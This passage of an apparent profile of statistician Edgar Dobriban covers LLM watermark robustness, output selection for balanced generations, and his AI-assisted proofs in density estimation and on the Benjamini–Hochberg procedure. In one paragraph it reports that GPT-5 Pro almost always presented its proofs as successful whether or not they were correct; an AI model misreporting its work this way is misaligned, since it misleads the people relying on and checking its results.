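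The method first writes each token as a string of bits. To produce the next token, the program takes five bits from the previous token, scrambles them with a random key and encodes them as a codeword of 12 bits. It then draws the bits of the next token so that they tend to agree with the codeword. Suppose the model gives the next bit a probability q of being 1, and let Y be the matching bit of the codeword. The program draws a random number V between 0 and 1 and sets the bit to 1 if

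(1 − Y + V)/2 ≤ q.

Without the key, Y looks like a coin flip, so the left side is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the bit is 1 with probability exactly q. The watermark therefore leaves the model's probabilities for the next token unchanged. The bit agrees with Y with probability 1 − |1/2 − q|, which is 100% if q = 1/2 and 60% if q = 0.9. Predictable text is hard to watermark because this probability falls to 50%, no better than chance, when the model is certain.

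The detector needs the key but not the prompt. It decodes each token's bits and compares the result with the message that the preceding token should have produced. About half the bits agree in ordinary text, and more agree in watermarked text. Each message depends on the preceding token rather than on position in the text, so deleting a word affects only the comparisons next to it.

Chao and colleagues generated 1,000 texts of each length with Llama 3 and counted a watermark as detected if the p-value was below one in a million. The table gives the detection rates for texts of 150 tokens, roughly a paragraph, with two earlier watermarks for comparison.

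| Change to the text | New method | Without error correction | Kirchenbauer and others | Christ and Gunn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.7% |
| 20% of tokens replaced | 59.0% | 51.3% | 49.8% | 41.5% |
| 20% of tokens deleted | 67.9% | 60.4% | 64.2% | 0.0% |
| Translated to Russian and back | 48.6% | 44.5% | 35.5% | 0.8% |
| Paraphrased | 37.6% | 37.2% | 31.9% | 15.8% |

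The Kirchenbauer watermark was easier to detect in unedited text, but it makes some tokens more likely than the model would, and it lowered text quality on a standard measure. Christ and Gunn's watermark depends on token positions, so it fails after deletions. Error correction itself added 4 to 8 percentage points in most rows, but almost nothing after paraphrasing.

Short texts remain difficult to detect. The new method detected 34.4% of unedited 30-token texts and at most 11.1% after any of the changes. The researchers did not test the method against attackers who know how the watermark works.

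### Choosing among a model's outputs

Only the provider of a commercial model can change how it draws tokens, but any user can generate many outputs and choose among them. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, used this kind of selection to control the mix of outputs. For example, a user may want pictures of doctors to show men and women equally often when an image generator produces mostly men.

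The basic method of Jiang and colleagues draws the desired attributes at random from the user's target, then generates outputs until it has one for each attribute drawn. The user doesn't need to know how often the generator produces each attribute. If 10% of the images show women and the user wants one image with an even chance of either gender, the method needs 5.6 images on average, because half the time it needs an image of a woman, which takes about ten tries, and half the time an image of a man, which takes about one. They proved that for a single output, no exact method can need fewer on average without knowing the generator's rates. For large sets, any possible saving becomes negligible as a share of the total. Other versions stop earlier and accept a small mismatch with the target. In a simulation with eight categories, generating about twice as many outputs as needed removed most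 of the mismatch.

Choosing among a generator's outputs can't balance the mix if some groups never appear. When a generator called HiDream made 1,000 headshots of people working in medicine, all showed young women, covering only three of the study's 16 combinations of gender, age and race. When the prompts named each combination, all 16 appeared, and the method then brought the mix very close to even. The researchers leave the choice of target mix to the user.

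### What he expects of statistics

In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), Dobriban reviewed what statistics can contribute to generative AI. He notes that generative models sample from learned probabilities and so come with no guarantee of correctness or safety. Tools such as calculators and web search help, but the model still controls how they are used and can make mistakes. He argues that statisticians can put adjustable "wrappers" around a model without access to its internal workings.

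His main example is a model that declines to answer when a risk score is too high. Suppose a developer has scored the answers to 99 typical prompts and sets the limit at the 95th smallest score. If a new prompt comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it exceeds the limit at most 5% of the time. This holds for any model and any score, but it guarantees only how often the model declines. Whether the remaining answers are safe depends on how good the score is.

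Dobriban also sees a role for statistics in testing models, because good new test questions are scarce. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a common source, has only six problems a year, and a score on so few questions is very uncertain. Most of the methods in the review were still in the research phase, and he wrote that their eventual usefulness "remains to be determined". The field had no comprehensive framework for evaluating generative models and no well-justified way to correct a model by changing the internal components that researchers link to a behavior.

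The review is about reliability and does not discuss catastrophic risk, regulation or a pause in AI development. His Wharton faculty page has no statement on those questions either.

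## Proving statistical theorems with AI, 2025 and 2026

Dobriban was already studying the reliability of language models when he began using them to prove theorems in October 2025. His first result took weeks of exchanges with GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. In July 2026, a newer model disproved a well-known conjecture in his field in about 90 minutes.

### Density estimation from contaminated data

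A probability density shows how common each value of a measurement is, and statisticians estimate it from a sample, much like smoothing a histogram. Dobriban and Patrick Chao, his coauthor on the first jailbreak paper, asked how well anyone can estimate the density at a chosen point when small errors have shifted the observations. The strength of the contamination, ε, limits the average distance between the true and shifted values, called a Wasserstein distance. Most earlier work on robust statistics assumes instead that a few observations may be wildly wrong and the rest are correct.

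Chao and Dobriban started around February 2021 and posted bounds on the minimax rate in August 2023. This rate describes how fast the best achievable worst-case error shrinks as data increase or contamination falls. They were confident about the effect of the sample size, but their lower and upper bounds on the effect of contamination did not match, and they didn't know which one to improve. As Dobriban (2025) recounts in *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance*, both needed improvement. The squared error is of order

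max{ n^(−2s/(2s+p)), ε^(2s/(s+1+p/r)) }.

Here n is the number of observations, p the number of dimensions and s the smoothness of the density. The number r sets how heavily large shifts count in the average distance. The table compares the contamination terms for p = 1, s = 1 and r = 2, ignoring constants.

| Result | Contamination term | Value at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, 2023 | ε^(4/3) | 0.002 |
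| True rate, 2025 | ε^(4/5) | 0.025 |
| Upper bound, 2023 | ε^(2/3) | 0.046 |

At this level of contamination, the first term of the formula falls below the second at about 250 observations, and more data hardly help after that.

For the upper bound, the two statisticians analyzed a standard estimator, a weighted count of the observations in a window of width h around the chosen point. A wide window blurs the density, which causes an error of about h. In a narrow window, small shifts in the observations change the count more. The 2023 proof limited the error from these shifts to ε/h² by treating every weight as if it changed at the steepest rate whenever its observation moved. GPT-5 Pro suggested following each observation along a straight line from its true position to its shifted one and adding up the changes in its weight. The weight changes only inside the window, which contains only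 a share of about h of the observations at any moment, so the bound falls to ε/h^(3/2). The two errors are equal when h = ε^(2/5), or about 0.16 in the example, and squaring that gives 0.025.

Proving the lower bound means showing that no estimator can do better. The proof adds a small bump to a smooth density, with a matching dip beside it. The bound depends on the largest bump that contamination of size ε can hide. The 2023 proof used an inequality that overstated the contamination needed, so it allowed only a small bump. GPT-5 Pro suggested the Benamou–Brenier formula, which treats the shift in the observations as a continuous flow. A bump of height h and width h disappears if the observations near it, a share of about h, each move by only about h². The root-mean-square distance is then h^(5/2), and setting this equal to ε gives h = ε^(2/5), which matches the upper bound.

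The result also shows that the standard estimator is optimal if the statistician widens the window to suit the contamination. By contrast, when a few observations can be arbitrarily wrong, estimators based on averaging can fail badly, so statisticians use methods related to the median.

### Working with GPT-5 Pro

Dobriban pasted parts of the manuscript into the chat window, asked for a better bound and checked the answer. Each answer took up to 25 minutes, and the project took hundreds of queries over a few weeks. He estimated that the model saved him up to several months.

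Dobriban spent much of his own time repairing the model's work. The model cited a textbook theorem to show that a suitable way to move the observations exists, but the theorem covered only ordinary Euclidean distance. It then suggested a chapter on a far more general setting, and only further searching turned up the right source, a 1996 paper by Gangbo and McCann. The model wrongly relied on the same textbook for two other steps. The harder of the two was to show that the observations don't pile up on the way from their true positions to their shifted ones. After the model had failed several times, Dobriban found a similar argument in work on curved spaces and sketched a proof, which the model completed.

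The model's output almost always described the proof as successful, whether or not it was correct. When Dobriban pointed out a mistake, the model typically produced a longer and more complicated repair, and this could go on for many rounds. He eventually gave up on some of the claims.

He wrote that he would have called the model's two ideas "creative" if a person had suggested them. He conceded that they might seem standard to specialists in optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. But the problem also required robust statistics and density estimation, and he didn't know of anyone who had published on all three together.

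### The Benjamini–Hochberg conjecture

Dobriban's next result with AI concerned the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported findings that are false. He had controlled the FDR in his doctoral work on longevity genes. The standard method is a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. A researcher with m p-values and a target level α compares the r-th smallest p-value with the cutoff αr/m, for each r from 1 to m. The researcher then takes the largest r for which the p-value is at or below its cutoff and reports the results with the r smallest p-values as findings.

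Suppose the five p-values are 0.004, 0.022, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.30, and α = 0.05. The cutoffs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last one below its cutoff, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure reports the first three as findings, including 0.022, which is above its own cutoff. The Bonferroni method, with a cutoff of 0.01 for every test, would report only one. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, each additional small p-value makes it easier for the others to count as findings.

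When the tests are independent, the FDR equals α times the share of true nulls, the hypotheses with no real effect. The FDR also stays below α under a particular kind of positive dependence. For arbitrary dependence, the only general guarantee is an upper bound of α times 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This factor is about 10.5 for 20,000 tests.

Two-sided Gaussian tests fall between these cases. Each test statistic has a normal distribution, and a value far from zero in either direction counts as evidence. Geneticists often use such tests because neighboring variants are correlated and the direction of an effect is unknown in advance. Simulations in the 2000s suggested that the FDR stays below α whatever the correlations. In a 2010 review, Benjamini called the evidence "simutheoretical" and noted that there was no complete proof. Ghosh and Sarkar still described the question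 as open in *Dependence-Aware False Discovery Rate Control in Two-Sided Gaussian Mean Testing* (2025).

### The counterexample

Dobriban (2026) showed in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* that the belief was wrong. The counterexample has three groups of tests and one shared standard normal factor, Z.

| Group | Share of tests | Mean | Effect of the shared factor |
|---|---|---|---|
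| True nulls | 96% | 0 | +0.3Z |
| Weaker signals | 1% | 2.4 | −0.3Z |
| Stronger signals | 3% | 4.4 | −0.72Z |

Each test also has its own independent noise, which brings its variance to 1. With independent tests and α = 0.01, the FDR would be 0.0096.

Z takes one value for the whole data set, so when it is far from zero, all the true nulls shift in the same direction and more of them look like real effects. A negative Z also strengthens the signals, so the procedure reports more findings and its cutoff becomes more lenient, which lets in more nulls. A positive Z weakens the signals, leaving fewer true findings to offset the false ones.

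For a given Z and a very large number of tests, the share of p-values below any cutoff approaches a value given by a known formula. The proof then only has to locate the procedure's cutoff. It divides the values of Z from −5 to 5 into 1,000 slices. For each slice, a program finds a range of cutoffs that are certainly too lenient and a stricter cutoff that certainly qualifies. The procedure's cutoff must lie between them, which gives a lower bound on the share of false findings.

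Computers normally round numbers, and the excess here is so small that rounding errors could matter. The program therefore uses interval arithmetic, which gives a range guaranteed to contain each exact value, and accepts an inequality only if the whole range satisfies it. Adding up the slices, weighted by their probabilities, gives an FDR above 0.0104 whenever the number of tests is large enough.

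In most data sets, the share of findings that are false is below the target. Dividing the certified contributions by their probabilities gives a false share of about 0.6% when Z is between −1 and 1, at least 6% when it is between 2 and 3, and at least 38% when it is between 3 and 4. Z exceeds 3 in only about one data set in 740, but without those data sets the certified total would be just under 0.01.

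Dobriban also simulated 100,000 data sets each with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tests. With 20,000 tests, the estimated FDR was 0.01036, with a 95% interval from 0.01016 to 0.01056. At the two smaller sizes, the intervals included 0.01, so the simulation showed no clear excess over that level.

The proof came from GPT-5.6 Pro. Dobriban gave it only the definition of the procedure and asked it to prove or disprove the conjecture. After about 90 minutes it returned the example, the proof and the code for the certificate, and he checked all of it. The model also drafted the paper, which he edited. An earlier model, GPT-5.5, had found no solution in about 20 hours with several agents, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture*.

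Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who has worked on versions of the procedure for dependent tests, called the conjecture "the most interesting open problem in my area of statistics". He also mourned the time when every key result was a human achievement to admire. Dobriban wrote that the excess was small, the result mattered mainly for theory, and its practical effects needed further study. He thought the proof combined known methods in an unusual way and called the outcome "not especially surprising".

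### How large the excess can be

The paper left open whether the FDR can exceed its target by more than a small amount. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, showed in October that it can. With enough tests, suitable examples have FDRs as close as desired to the values in the table. One-sided tests count only values in one direction as evidence.

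| Target level | Two-sided tests | One-sided tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0136 | 0.0183 |
| 0.05 | 0.0629 | 0.0810 |
| 0.10 | 0.1209 | 0.1516 |

The true worst case may be higher still. Lei's examples also use a shared factor. In the limiting two-sided case with a target of 0.01, the share of findings that are false equals the target in 84% of data sets, but in about one in 1,800 every finding is false. The ratio of the FDR to the target grows without bound as the target falls, so no fixed multiple of the target limits the FDR at every target. The ratio grows very slowly, though, and Lei's approximation for small targets puts it at about 1.7 when the target is one in a million. He conjectured that no other pattern of Gaussian correlations gives a substantially higher FDR at small targets, and neither he nor GPT-5.6 Sol could disprove this.

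Dobriban had also asked about smaller numbers of tests. Lyu and Wang (2026) partly answered this question for one-sided tests in *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence*. They constructed an example with six true nulls and two real effects in which the FDR is 5% above its target. In the restricted class they studied, where a single factor drives all the tests, the FDR can exceed its target only when there are at least eight tests, and never by more than about 13%. The real effects in the example follow unusual distributions, so it does not describe ordinary shifts in a mean.

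Both Dobriban's and Lei's two-sided examples mix true nulls with real effects. When every null is true, any finding is false, so the FDR is the probability of reporting at least one. Zhang (2026) proved in *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* that in this case the FDR stays within its target for any fixed number of tests if the level is low enough, and for three tests at level 0.05. The general case is still open.

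Proven upper limits on the false discovery rate for realistic data are much higher than the rates in known examples. Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, studied correlations that fade with the distance between tests, as they might along a genome, and proved a limit that does not grow with the number of tests. In one of their two-sided cases, with every null hypothesis true and a target of 0.05, the limit is 14.6 times the target. The older general guarantee is tighter for up to about a million tests.

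Researchers who need a firm guarantee can use a modified procedure. Ghosh and Sarkar (2026), in *Further Results on Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, adjust each p-value according to how well the other test statistics predict the corresponding test statistic. The adjustment keeps the FDR at or below its target if the researcher knows the correlations or can estimate them from separate data. In some cases it also finds effects that the original procedure misses.

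### Expertise and education

In his December 2025 account, Dobriban called human expertise "indispensable". He had some 15 years of research experience and a working knowledge of optimal transport, and he thought using the AI tools of the time for advanced mathematics would be effectively impossible without such skills. He concluded that students should still learn the same basic mathematics and that education would become more important, because people with stronger skills could do more with AI. He thought someone who knew the basics of an advanced field might now tackle harder problems in it than before. He also expected AI to take over long routine calculations, leaving mathematicians more energy for creative work.

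The disproof seven months later needed much less from him. He used his expertise to choose the question and check the answer, but he didn't supply a draft proof, correct wrong turns or suggest a missing step, as he had for the density result. The question was already famous among specialists, and because of the certificate, a program that anyone can run handles the most delicate numerical work. But a reader still needs training to judge whether the rest of the argument is sound. After the result, he wrote in a post quoted by The Decoder that "the capability improvement is quite real."
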